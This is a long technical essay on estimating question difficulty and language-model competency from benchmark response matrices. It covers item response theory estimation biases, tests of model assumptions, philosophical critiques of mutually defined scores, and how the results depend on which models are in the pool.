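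Erling Andersen proved that when people answer only two questions, estimating the Rasch model's question difficulties and people's abilities together gives the wrong difficulties, however many people answer. Winsteps' *JMLE is inconsistent!*, a help page for a program that fits Rasch models, explains that even with infinite data, joint estimation would report a gap of two units between the difficulties when the true gap is one. Malay Ghosh later showed that the estimates remain wrong for any fixed number of questions.

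Andersen suggested multiplying the estimates by $(k-1)/k$, where $k$ is the number of questions. For competencies estimated from a long benchmark, $k$ is instead the number of language models. The correction implies that joint estimation stretches the gaps between competencies by a factor of 2 with two models, 1.25 with five and about 1.03 with thirty. The bias shrinks as models are added because each difficulty is estimated from more answers, so a model's own answer has less influence on the difficulties used to estimate its competency. The correction is exact for two models and approximate for larger pools.

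When every model has answered every question, the bias stretches the scale without changing the ranking. It still affects predicted success rates and claims about how far ahead one model is. According to Winsteps, the bias is usually smaller than the standard error. This is less reassuring for a large benchmark, because adding questions reduces the standard error but not the bias. With thirty models, and 3,000 questions that only A solved against 1,000 that only B solved, the bias and the standard error would both be about 0.04.

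Joint estimation approaches the right values if the numbers of models and questions grow together. Shelby Haberman proved this for the Rasch model in 1977, under conditions on how fast the two numbers grow. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) extends the approach to more flexible formulas by capping the size of the estimates, which also prevents infinite difficulty estimates.

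Chen and colleagues explain that the typical error in the predicted chances of success then shrinks with the square root of the number of models or the number of questions, whichever is smaller. The main EIP study has 30 models and 35,550 questions, so adding questions would improve the estimates very little. The guarantee for difficulty covers only the average error over all the questions. Chen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that even the worst difficulty estimate eventually becomes accurate.

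### Assuming a distribution

Marginal maximum likelihood estimates question difficulties without first estimating each test-taker's competency. It treats the competencies as random draws from a population, usually with a normal distribution, and averages the probability of the answers over all the values a competency could take. The analyst scores the test-takers afterwards. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) presents marginal and conditional estimation as the two standard remedies for the incidental parameters problem.

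Averaging over the test-takers suits an exam, which has many more test-takers than questions. A benchmark with thirty models and thousands of questions has far more unknown difficulties than unknown competencies, so the analyst needs to average over a distribution of difficulties instead. This would again give a gap of 1.10 between A and B, provided the assumed distribution could reproduce how many questions both models solved and how many both failed.

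A fully Bayesian analysis assumes distributions for competencies, difficulties and discriminations, then updates them with the answers. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) did this for 1,000 open-weight models on the whole of MMLU. They rejected joint estimation because of the incidental parameters problem, but that problem would have been minor with so many models and questions. In a Rasch fit to the same data, Andersen's correction would change the competencies by 0.1% and the difficulties by less than 0.01%.

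The assumed distribution also had little influence on the estimated difficulties. It had a standard deviation of 1, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.24 and ranged from −5.00 to 7.12. A small pool would provide much less evidence to correct a poor assumption.

The competencies of real language models may also be far from normally distributed. Jiang and colleagues generated artificial response matrices under 18,000 conditions, with question properties and competency distributions taken from six benchmarks, and tried four kinds of estimation software on them. The classical methods were sometimes infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable difficulties and rankings when the pool was small or the competencies were not normally distributed.

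### Equal accuracy means equal competency

Conditional estimation works because, under the Rasch formula, a model's total score is a sufficient statistic for its competency. In the log-probability of the response matrix, each model's competency is multiplied by the number of questions it solved, and the rest of its answer pattern doesn't affect that term. Two models with the same total on the same questions therefore always get the same competency estimate. Likewise, the number of models that solved a question is a sufficient statistic for its difficulty.

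On a complete matrix, a Rasch leaderboard therefore ranks models in the same order as an accuracy leaderboard, and a correct answer to a hard question counts no more than a correct answer to an easy one. In the invented four-model matrix, C and D tie under Rasch, whereas EIP ranked D first.

Difficulty matters when models answer different questions. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a model with a competency of 2.0 that answers only questions of difficulty 1.0, and another with a competency of −0.5 that answers only questions of difficulty −1.5. Each model's competency is one unit above the difficulty of its questions, so both score about 73%. IRT can distinguish them if other models have answered both kinds of question.

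In the 2PL model, the total score is no longer a sufficient statistic for competency, because a correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. Two language models with equal accuracy can therefore get different competency estimates. Takayama and Shimizu found this on MMLU's questions about high-school government and politics. Language models with similar average results fell into several bands of estimated competency, and those derived from Mistral, a family of open-weight models, were mostly in the upper band. When the researchers weighted each question by its discrimination, the bands nearly merged into a single curve. They caution that this merging follows from how the 2PL model calculates competency and doesn't show that the differences between families disappeared.

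Even in the 2PL model, solving a harder question adds no more to a model's fitted competency than solving an easier one with the same discrimination, as long as all the models answer both. Some hard questions have no effect on the fitted competency. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions had a discrimination of zero, meaning that success on them was unrelated to the fitted competency. Many of the models were probably close to guessing on these questions.

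The comparison of A and B also depends on discrimination. The difficulty still cancels, but the ratio becomes $e^{a(\theta_A - \theta_B)}$, where $a$ is the question's discrimination. With a competency gap of 1.10, A is nine times as likely as B to be the only solver when the discrimination is 2, but only 1.7 times as likely when it is 0.5. To estimate the gap from the 300 and 100 questions, the analyst has to know their discriminations, which are estimated from the same response matrix.

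The 2PL calculation therefore has its own circularity. A question counts for more if success on it agrees with the overall ranking, and the ranking depends on how much each question counts. Takayama and Shimizu fit the model by alternating between estimating competencies with the questions' properties held fixed and estimating those properties with competencies held fixed. They point out that the calculation can settle on an answer that isn't the best fit. EIP has only one stable answer for a given matrix, and the Rasch model has only one best fit once the zero is fixed, provided that fit is finite.

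### Testing the assumptions

If the Rasch model is right, the competency gap between A and B is the same on different groups of questions, which an evaluator can check. Suppose A solves 200 mathematics questions that B fails, and B solves 50 that A fails, while for law the counts are 100 and 50. The estimated gaps are 1.39 for mathematics and 0.69 for law. They differ by about three times the standard error of the difference, which is too much to attribute to chance. The two models would then need separate competencies for mathematics and law.

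This checks whether one dimension, a single number per model, is enough to account for a model's results on every kind of question. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that it may be, since language models all learn by predicting internet text and this shared objective could dominate their performance everywhere.

The evidence from MMLU is mixed on whether a single ability explains models' results. Takayama and Shimizu examined how results on different questions correlate across models. For high-school psychology, the leading axis explained 64% of the variation, almost 13 times as much as the next. For abstract algebra, it explained 26%, only 1.7 times as much as the next. However, nearly half of the algebra questions had zero discrimination, so much of the remaining variation may come from guessing rather than another ability.

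Paquin and Jain gave each model one competency for science and mathematics subjects and another for all other subjects. The two competencies had a correlation of 0.965, and the analysis almost ruled out a correlation above 0.99. Using two competencies also improved predictions for the 5% of answers that the researchers had held back, but across these roughly 700,000 answers, the probability assigned to a typical answer rose by only about 0.035%.

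One number summarizes most of these models well, but a few poorly. In 83.5% of cases, the two competencies were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. For Qwen2-72B, competency in science and mathematics was ahead by 0.88 standard deviations. Paquin and Jain say that models with large gaps in this direction tend to be tuned for reasoning.

IRT also assumes local independence, meaning that once a model's competency and the questions' difficulties are fixed, its answer to one question carries no information about its answer to another. Rasch made this assumption in the original formula, taking each answer to be independent of the answers to the preceding questions. Several questions about the same passage can violate this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. Comparing A and B also requires different models to answer independently, which is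 doubtful if one is a modified copy of the other.

To test for dependence between questions, an analyst subtracts the predicted chance of success from each answer's score and checks whether the remainders for any two questions correlate. This correlation is the Q3 statistic, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calculated it for several benchmarks and found averages close to zero, such as 0.004 for HellaSwag. About 1% of question pairs in HellaSwag and in ARC, a set of science exam questions, exceeded the usual threshold of 0.20, compared with 0.2% in GSM8K.

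These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The fit adjusts each model's competency to that model's answers, which pushes the average of the remaining correlations towards zero even when some groups of questions are strongly dependent. A small share of pairs can also involve every question. If 1,000 questions came in 100 groups of ten near-copies, only 0.9% of pairs would fall within a group, yet the test would contain little more information than 100 separate questions. The analyst needs to look at which pairs exceed the threshold.

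Paquin and Jain go further and treat the subject as the unit of evidence when they study what makes MMLU questions difficult, because questions in a subject share topics, sources and authors. They consider the effective sample size for this purpose closer to the 57 subjects than to the 14,042 questions.

The shape of the formula also needs testing. The Rasch model predicts a success rate close to zero on a very hard question, but a model that guesses among four options is right about 25% of the time. Suppose A and B follow the Rasch model except that they guess whenever they don't know the answer. A is then 2.8 times as likely as B to be the only solver of the easy question in the earlier table, but only 1.3 times as likely to be the only solver of the hard one. Difficulty no longer cancels, so the estimated gap between A and B depends on how many hard questions the benchmark contains. An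 evaluator can detect this by comparing the gap on easy questions with the gap on hard ones, preferably using other models' results to sort the questions.

A formula that omits guessing can also produce a false finding. Paquin and Jain measured how steeply each model's accuracy fell as science and mathematics questions required longer chains of reasoning. The decline was steeper for more competent models, with a correlation of −0.772 between competency and the slope. But when they simulated models that guessed but had no such tendency, the correlation was even stronger, at −0.899. Weak models can't fall far below the guessing rate, so their decline looks gentle. After they added guessing to the formula, a much smaller effect remained.

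### What simulated answers can establish

Kang's study, from May 2026, compares simple averages with the 2PL model when some results are missing. Kang assigned competencies and difficulties to invented systems and tests, drew successes and failures from the 2PL formula, and removed part of the results. The rank correlations with the true order show how well each method did:

| Scenario | Results available | Simple average | 2PL fit |
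|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clinical trials | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Cybersecurity products | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the clinical scenario, a drug tested only at the three easiest hospitals ranked sixth of ten by average success, although its true rank was ninth. Kang also varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulty over 150 conditions. When weaker systems tended to take easier tests, the correlation for simple averaging fell as low as 0.24, while the average correlation for the 2PL fit never fell below 0.993. When results were missing at random, the lowest correlation for simple averaging was 0.77.

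The study shows that averages mislead when systems take tests of different difficulty. It can't show that IRT would correct the problem on a real benchmark, because the method being tested uses the same formula that generated the answers. Each system had a single competency, its results were independent, and success always rose with competency. Real language models may violate these assumptions. Kang acknowledges that the design "intentionally favors methods capable of modeling item difficulty" and doesn't prove that real benchmarks follow the 2PL model.

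The scenario based on language models doesn't fill the gap because its individual results are simulated, although it uses the names of 12 real models and the eight tasks of GLUE, an older language benchmark. Kang reports that the fit correctly identified CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, as the hardest task, but the simulation had already given CoLA the highest difficulty. The simulation also supplied 500 attempts for each model on each task, whereas a real response matrix often has only one answer from each model to each question.

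Kang says the fit maximizes a marginal likelihood, but the printed formula gives every system its own competency instead of averaging over competencies. The formula describes joint estimation, with assumed distributions that pull the estimates away from extreme values. The method's success with 8 to 12 systems shows that such estimation can recover a ranking when the formula is right and the data are plentiful.

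A more demanding test would start with a complete response matrix from real models. The evaluator could hide most of the weak models' answers to hard questions and most of the strong models' answers to easy ones, fit the IRT model to the rest, and compare the resulting ranking with the one from the full matrix. The IRT model might not recover that ranking, because the answers would come from real models instead of being simulated with the IRT formula.

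## Is it a fault that difficulty and competency define each other?

Zhang and colleagues keep the circularity, writing on their conference poster that it "is not a flaw but the core design". They argue that nobody can judge a question's difficulty without knowing which models failed it, or a model's strength without knowing which questions it solved. Of the alternatives, expert labels take a lot of work, and labels from a single model carry that model's biases. They call their own scores "objective, falsifiable, and reproducible" because the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion and anyone with the same response matrix will get the same numbers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2026), which applies IRT to the outputs of thousands of language models, likewise calls its analysis "more objective" because it excludes human opinions of difficulty.

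The philosopher of science John Norton would accept part of this defence. In *Circularity* (2020), he argues that a critic who finds a circle must still show that it does harm. Failure-based difficulty can be circular in its definitions, calculations and validation, and the harm is different in each case.

### Circular definitions

Norton calls a circle vicious if it leads to a contradiction, and a strict reading of the two definitions does. On that reading, a question is hard if every strong model fails it, and a model is strong if it solves at least one hard question. A strong model would then have solved a question that every strong model fails, which is impossible, so there are no strong models. But if there are no strong models, every question counts as hard because no strong model has solved it, and any model with at least one correct answer is strong, which contradicts the conclusion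 that there are none.

The poster avoids the contradiction by defining a strong model as one that solves questions *other* strong models cannot. EIP's equations avoid it by using degrees of difficulty and competency instead of yes-or-no definitions.

Circular reasoning can be consistent and still allow more than one answer. Norton's example is John Dalton's atomic theory. Dalton needed the relative weights of atoms to work out the formula of water, but he needed the formula to work out the weights. His evidence was compatible with H₂O, HO, HO₂ and many other formulas, and he chose HO. Chemists took more than half a century to gather enough other facts to settle on H₂O.

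A response matrix leaves a similar choice open. In the five-model simulation, EIP ranked M1 above the equally accurate M2, while the Rasch model tied them, because the two methods give different weight to correct answers on hard questions. The matrix can't show which weighting is right, so the choice is a convention until other evidence settles it.

Norton has no objection to conventions, which physicists also use. The harm comes from presenting a convention as a finding, which begs the question. For example, the simulation's "true" ranking already assumed the preferred weighting.

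### Circular calculations

Calculating each number from the other is the least troubling of the three circles. Norton gives the example of a yin-yang symbol with a total area of 1. The black area equals the white area, and the white area equals 1 minus the black area. Each equation gives one area in terms of the other, but together they have a single solution, in which both areas are one half. Chess ratings work similarly. A win counts for more against a highly rated opponent, whose own rating comes from other games.

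Scientists can also measure two quantities through their joint effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a theory of this that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. If the volume of a gas responds to temperature and pressure in the right pattern, a scientist can construct scales for both from the volumes alone. One requirement is that the order of the temperatures, judged by their effect on volume, is the same at every pressure. For a benchmark, the equivalent would be that a more competent model is more likely to answer each question correctly. Data can violate this requirement, in which case the scales can't be constructed this way.

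EIP has no such requirement. It gives a solution for any matrix that passes its checks for division by zero, but having one solution doesn't guarantee that it means anything. Norton illustrates this with the infinite series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no ordinary sum because its running total alternates between 1 and 0. Yet if we call the sum $S$, everything after the first term is $-S$, so $S = 1 - S$ and $S$ must be one half.

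### The coin-toss test

Suppose we fill a matrix of 30 models and 35,550 questions by tossing a fair coin for each answer. All the questions are then equally hard and all the models equally competent. Every question will almost certainly have at least one success and one failure, so EIP keeps them all.

Because the models fail almost equally often, each failure adds almost the same amount to a question's difficulty. With the usual damping factor of 0.85,

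$$\frac{\text{difficulty}(q)}{\text{average difficulty}} \approx 0.15 + 0.85 \times \frac{\text{number of models that failed } q}{15}$$

Among this many questions, chance alone will probably produce one that about 26 models failed and another that only about 4 failed. Their estimated difficulties are 1.62 and 0.38 times the average. If the highest score is set to 100, the lowest is about 23. EIP thus assigns a wide range of difficulties to questions that are equally difficult.

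Some of the other results would look suspicious, while others would not:

| | Coin tosses (calculated) | Real models |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest competency, if the highest is 100 | about 98 | 15.4 or lower |
| Rank correlation of difficulties from half the pool with those from the full pool | about 0.7 | 0.938 |
| Kendall correlation between EIP and accuracy rankings | about 0.78 | 0.849 |

We could tell that the coins were fair because the competencies would be nearly equal. But suppose we shuffle each model's right and wrong answers among the questions in a real matrix. Every model keeps its accuracy, so the competencies still look like an ordinary leaderboard, even though the difficulties now reflect only chance.

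The half-pool comparison is better evidence that the real difficulty scores are not just noise. Zhang and colleagues removed 15 of the 30 models at random, recalculated the difficulties, and repeated this 50 times. If the models' answers were coin tosses, the recalculated difficulties would still correlate with the full scores at about 0.7, because the remaining models supplied half of the answers behind the full scores. The reported correlation of 0.938 is well above that, so the models must agree considerably about which questions they fail.

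Convergence provides no such evidence. EIP converged in nine rounds both on the real data and on every synthetic matrix in the speed tests, the largest of which had a million questions and 2,000 models.

### Could the answers prove the method wrong?

The Rasch model would also produce difficulties from coin tosses, and a test of fit would not reject it, because fair coins are a special case of the model in which competency equals difficulty for every answer. With 30 models answering each question and a 50% success rate, each difficulty has a standard error of about 0.37, and the estimates would vary by about that much. An analyst who compared the two could conclude that there is no evidence that the questions differ in difficulty.

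Tests of fit reveal other problems. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of mathematics and law questions. Half of the models solve every mathematics question and no law questions, and the other half do the reverse. EIP and the Rasch model both give every model the same competency and every question the same difficulty, so the Rasch model predicts a 50% chance of success for every answer. But if answers were independent with a 50% chance of success, a model would almost never get all the mathematics questions right and all the law questions wrong. The Rasch model therefore fails the test, which shows that one competency per model isn't enough.

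EIP doesn't assign a probability to any answer, so no pattern of answers can contradict it. This weakens the claim that it is falsifiable. The poster argues that a question's difficulty must fall if competent models consistently solve it. That allows a particular question's difficulty to be corrected, but it doesn't test the method, because EIP recalculates the score whenever new answers arrive. To make EIP falsifiable, evaluators could fix the scores, state in advance which questions a new model is likely to fail, and then test the model.

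### Circular validation

Checking scores against the answers used to compute them is harmful because the scores can pass even if they measure nothing. Zhang and colleagues say that the correlation between EIP and accuracy "validates" EIP as an enhancement of accuracy-based ranking. But every correct answer raises both a model's accuracy and its EIP score, so the two rankings would correlate at about 0.78 even if coin tosses decided which answers were correct. The correlation also can't show that EIP's changes to the accuracy ranking are improvements.

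The explanation for individual changes has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues attribute Gemini-1.5-Pro's lead over GPT-4o to its results on harder questions, but EIP's own scores determine which questions are harder. The paper's breakdown by difficulty sensibly leaves out one model at a time, apparently so that a model's own answers don't affect the difficulties used to describe it. But a method that rewards success on hard questions will always move models that answer them correctly up the ranking, so the explanation describes what the method does without giving a reason to prefer its ranking.

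The comparison with human judges is different because the judges' choices were not in the response matrix. EIP could have disagreed with the majority, so its agreement is evidence for the difficulty scores, though not for the competency scores.

In Norton's example from archaeology, historians' dates and radiocarbon dates for the same artifacts disagreed at first because researchers had wrongly assumed that the original level of radioactive carbon had always been the same. They used artifacts of known age to correct for the changing level, and could then use each kind of date to check the other. This worked because historical records and carbon measurements are separate sources of evidence, whereas EIP scores and accuracy both summarize the same evidence.

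### If difficulty is only what the method measures

Zhang and colleagues could reply that there is nothing further to validate. They say that difficulty "cannot be precisely defined" and therefore "operationalize" it through model failure. The idea of defining a concept by how it is measured goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who had to ask what his pressure measurements meant after he reached pressures at which every existing gauge broke down. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he held that a concept "is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". On this view, length is whatever the procedure for measuring it gives.

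This view, called operationalism, suits failure-based difficulty in one respect, since whether a question is hard may depend on the model pool as well as the question. Bridgman admired Einstein's similar discovery that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the observer as well as the events.

But operationalism has consequences that evaluators may not want. Bridgman wrote that different operations define different concepts and should strictly have different names. The failure rate, Rasch difficulty and EIP difficulty would then be three separate concepts, and each new model pool might add more. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that so many concepts would make a simple, unified science impossible. Bridgman let scientists keep a single name for practical reasons if the different procedures agreed wherever both applied. He also held that concepts have no meaning beyond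 the range of actual experiments, so a difficulty score from 2024 models would have no meaning for a much stronger model until someone tested that model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes another objection, from Donald Gillies. If the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and it is pointless to ask whether it measures the concept correctly. Then no human judgment could have counted for or against EIP. Yet Zhang and colleagues ran a human study, and they also write about "misestimation" of difficulty, which makes sense only if there is something to estimate. In practice, they use a broader meaning of difficulty than their definition allows. Bridgman himself later said that his statement about synonymy went too far when taken out of context.

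### How physicists calibrated thermometers without a thermometer

The philosopher Hasok Chang studied how scientists escaped a similar circle in measuring temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, explains what he calls the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). A scientist wants to know the temperature but can observe only something else, such as the volume of mercury in a tube. Converting volume to temperature requires a law connecting the two, but testing that law requires already knowing the temperature.

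The choice of liquid made a large difference. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26, although all three matched at 0 and 100. Evaluators face the same problem with competency. They can observe only answers, so they need a rule for converting answers to competency, such as EIP's sharing rules or the Rasch formula. There are no known competencies to check the rule against.

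In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers that required almost no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 °C and another, made with a different glass, read 354 °C. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 °C up to about 340 °C.

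The equivalent test for a benchmark is to compute difficulty from separate groups of models and compare the results, as Bao and colleagues did with failure rates. Passing this test may not be enough to show that a method is good, though failing it can rule a method out. According to the NYU notes, several types of thermometer might each have been self-consistent and still have disagreed with one another. Similarly, EIP and the failure rate could both pass and still rank questions differently.

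Chang calls the gradual improvement of instruments and scales "epistemic iteration". Each stage uses existing knowledge, even if it is imperfect, to find and correct errors. In Daniel Fahrenheit's experiments on mixing hot and cold liquids, for example, the temperature of the vessel affected the result. The vessel therefore needed to start at the mixture's final temperature, which the experiment was meant to find. Chang's suggested solution, according to NYU, is to start with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeat the experiment until the error is small enough.

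EIP also proceeds in rounds, but every round reuses the same answers, whereas each repetition of the mixing experiment produces a new measurement. EIP is closer to Newton's method, which finds a solution to an equation by successive approximation but doesn't test whether the equation is the right one. A benchmark would come closer to Chang's iteration if evaluators used the first scores to find suspicious questions, checked those questions by hand, tested new models and then revised both the questions and the scoring rule.

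### Construct validity and causes

Psychologists have long had to measure things that no single procedure defines, such as intelligence or anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that such a concept gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it to other concepts and to observations. Researchers check predictions derived from the network. If one fails, the test may not measure the concept, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed.

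On this view, difficulty and competency can explain each other as long as the network also connects them to other things. For example, questions with high difficulty scores might take people longer, require more steps to solve, and be failed more often by new models. Agreement with human judges is only one such connection, so the network is thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that calibration with the Rasch model gives repeatable results but is often only a first step towards measuring a psychological attribute.

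Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argue instead in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Correlation isn't enough, since two things can be correlated without one causing the other.

A difficulty score computed from failures can't meet this requirement by itself, because a summary of failures can't cause those failures. Some property of the question has to cause them, such as the number of steps in the solution. Zhang and colleagues write that difficulty "is not an inherent property" but emerges from successes and failures. If that is all difficulty is, by the causal standard EIP describes results without measuring anything. If the scores instead track a property of the question, researchers could look for it by experiment, for instance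 by adding a step to a problem, changing nothing else, and checking whether more models fail.

The causal standard is probably too demanding for some uses. An evaluator who wants a short test that gives the same result as a long one doesn't need to know why models fail a question. But someone who claims that a model is better at reasoning because it solved hard questions is making a claim about causes.

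### When mutual definition is acceptable

For most uses, the most important condition is that the scores predict something that wasn't used to compute them. Chess players trust their ratings because the ratings predict the results of future games. Zhang and colleagues could test this directly with their data by computing difficulty from 20 of the 30 models and using it to predict which questions each of the other ten fails. They could then compare those predictions with ones based on each question's failure rate among the same 20 models. If EIP's scores predict the failures better, that is a good reason to give more weight to the failures of competent models. Otherwise, the extra calculation doesn't improve the prediction.

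Competency needs a separate test, such as computing it from five benchmarks and using it to predict how the models rank on the sixth. The existing experiment compared the rankings with and without each benchmark, which doesn't test this because both rankings include the other five benchmarks.

The scores should also vary more than they would by chance, which evaluators can check by shuffling each model's answers. Difficulties estimated from separate groups of models should be similar. If the data don't determine a choice, such as how much extra a hard question should count, the evaluator should say that it is a choice and show how the ranking changes under other reasonable weightings.

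Good predictions still don't establish that the scores measure difficulty. If the answer key is wrong on a question, strong models will fail it this year, and next year's stronger models will probably fail it too.

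## How far do the results depend on which models took the test?

In the earlier three-model example, removing model A turns q3 from the hardest question into one that all the remaining models solve. No single model has that much influence in a large pool, but every failure-based difficulty still depends on the models tested. Zhang and colleagues examined this for EIP by removing, regrouping and copying the 30 models in their main study.

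### Removing models at random

The researchers removed between 1 and 15 randomly chosen models and compared the new scores with those from the full pool. With half the models removed, the question rankings still correlated with the original ones at 0.938, and the model rankings at 0.993.

Two separate pools of 15 models would agree less closely, because the remaining 15 models are also part of the full pool they were compared with. If difficulty were a simple average over models, a correlation of 0.938 between one half and the full pool would correspond to about 0.76 between the two halves.

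The other removal results follow almost exactly from the size of the pool. Suppose the answers of any two models correlate equally, at $c$. Average difficulties from $k$ models then correlate with those from all $n$ models at

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1+(n-1)c)/n}{(1+(k-1)c)/k}}$$

Setting $c$ to 0.175 gives 0.938 for 15 of 30 models. The same value predicts the other results:

| Models kept | Reported correlation | Predicted from pool size |
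|---|---|---|
| 29 at random | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 25 at random | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| 20 at random | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Open-weight models only (26) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Proprietary models only (4) | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Random removal therefore mostly measures how many models are left and how much two models agree on average.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that open-weight models, which anyone can download, can rival proprietary models at estimating difficulty. But 26 of the 30 models they list are open-weight. The four proprietary models estimate difficulty slightly better than four random models should, and the 26 open-weight models estimate it worse than 26 random models should. We would expect this from EIP, which gives more weight to the failures of strong models.

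### Pools of large or small models

Zhang and colleagues also calculated difficulties separately from small models (under 10 billion parameters), medium ones, and large ones (over 50 billion), and repeated the comparison with human judges. The mixed pool matched the human majority on 90.0% of the 70 pairs. The single-size pools matched it on 38.6% to 64.3%, and the large models apparently had the lowest figure.

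The 38.6% agreement is lower than a coin toss would give, probably because of ties rather than because questions that are easy for people are hard for large models. In the large pool, 58% of the questions were "overly easy", meaning every large model solved them, so the results can't rank one of them above another. About a third of randomly chosen pairs would contain two such questions. Agreement with people was also above chance for every single-size pool according to Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement. That is hard to reconcile with 38.6% unless many pairs were tied and counted as disagreements.

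The pools also had different numbers of models. At most five of the 30 models count as large (DeepSeek-V3 and the four proprietary models, whose sizes are undisclosed), five are medium and 20 are small. Zhang and colleagues credit the mixed pool's success to its diversity, but some of that success probably comes from having more models. Drawing random mixed pools of five would separate the two explanations. Diversity does seem to matter, though, because over 30% of the questions were solved by none of the 20 small models. In the mixed pool, fewer than 3% of the questions were solved by every model or by none.

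### Adding copies

Adding many weak models to a leaderboard might make every question look harder. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added two identical copies of each of the ten weakest models, for a total of 50 models. The new difficulties correlated with the old ones at 0.997. The top 20 models kept their ranks, and none of the bottom ten moved more than two places. This fits the earlier breakdown of question 14703, in which the failures of weak models contributed little to the question's difficulty.

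Copies of strong models are a harder test. Suppose we add an exact copy of A to the three-model example:

| | A | Copy of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.461 | – | 0.302 | 0.238 |
| After | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.277 | 0.235 |

B now ranks first, although no model's answers have changed. A used to receive all of q2's difficulty because it was the only model that solved it, but now it shares that difficulty with the copy. The effect would be much smaller with thousands of questions, but it matters because developers often build new models from the best open-weight ones. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues added one artificial model that answered between 80% and 99% of the questions correctly. None of the original 30 models moved more than two places, but the artificial model wasn't a copy of any of them.

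They also looked for questions dominated by one family of related models, meaning that the family supplied over 90% of the question's difficulty and at least two of its models failed it. Only 246 of the 35,550 questions met this definition, 232 of them because of the Qwen family, and none was among the 1,000 hardest. The absence of dominated questions among the hardest is less reassuring than it sounds, because a question that most of the pool fails has failures from many families and can hardly be dominated by one. The 90% threshold would also miss a question where one family supplied half the difficulty.

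### Errors that the whole pool shares

Suppose 27 of the 30 models fail a question because the web pages they all trained on repeat the same false statement. Any 15 of the models will include at least 12 that fail, so the failure rate in a random half is always at least 80%. The question will look reliably hard no matter how many times an evaluator repeats the experiment.

Splitting the models by a trait that might affect the results, such as age, is a better test than splitting them at random. For MMLU, Paquin and Jain found that question difficulties estimated from random halves of their 1,000 models correlated at 0.992. When they compared 99 older models, from families such as Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2, with 606 recent ones, the correlation was only 0.832. Difficulties from the older group are noisier because the group is small, but they estimate that the correlation could still have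 reached 0.967 despite the noise. Some questions therefore became easier or harder relative to others as models changed. This comparison would still not detect a mistake that both generations make.

### A thousand models are not a thousand test-takers

Many entries on a public leaderboard are variants of the same models. A developer or hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, trains it a little further on new data (fine-tuning), and submits the result under a new name. The variants can answer much of what the original could and make many of the same mistakes. Unrelated developers also train on much of the same web text, and some train on the output of other companies' models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 entries contained 869 distinct models, which fell into 50 combinations of family and size.

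Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when observations come in groups. If $n$ models fall into equal groups of $m$, and the answers within a group correlate at $\rho$ after allowing for competency, the effective number of independent models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For estimating a question's failure rate, 1,000 models in 50 groups of 20 are equivalent to 345 independent models if the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, 95 if it is 0.5, and 50 if the models in a group always answer alike. When half of the models fail a question, the standard error of the failure rate is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent models but 5.1 points with 95 independent models.

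Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy a problem for statistics that count models but not for question difficulties, because 1,000 models still provide plenty of evidence. This is reasonable for random error, but less so for weaknesses shared within a large model family. Llama models made up 319 of the 1,000 entries, so a question that they are unusually likely to get wrong will look harder than it would in a pool with fewer of them. The close agreement between random halves doesn't rule this out, because both halves contain many Llama models.

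Asking the same model again doesn't add a test-taker either. As Takayama and Shimizu note, repeated queries can reduce the noise in one model's results but don't create more independent respondents. Suppose models succeed on a question half of the time on average, but their individual success rates vary with a standard deviation of 30 points:

| Answers collected | Standard error of the average success rate |
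|---|---|
| 12 models, 1 attempt each | 14.4 points |
| 12 models, 32 attempts each | 8.9 points |
| 12 models, unlimited attempts | 8.7 points |
| 384 models, 1 attempt each | 2.6 points |

The second and fourth rows both use 384 answers. After the first few attempts, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 12 models.

### Few models and many questions

Adding questions doesn't solve this problem. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tested several IRT programs on simulated matrices with 200 to 5,000 models or questions. Adding questions made the competency estimates more accurate but did little for the estimates of difficulty and discrimination. Adding models improved the difficulty and discrimination estimates but did little for competency. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the question estimates fell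 with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models.

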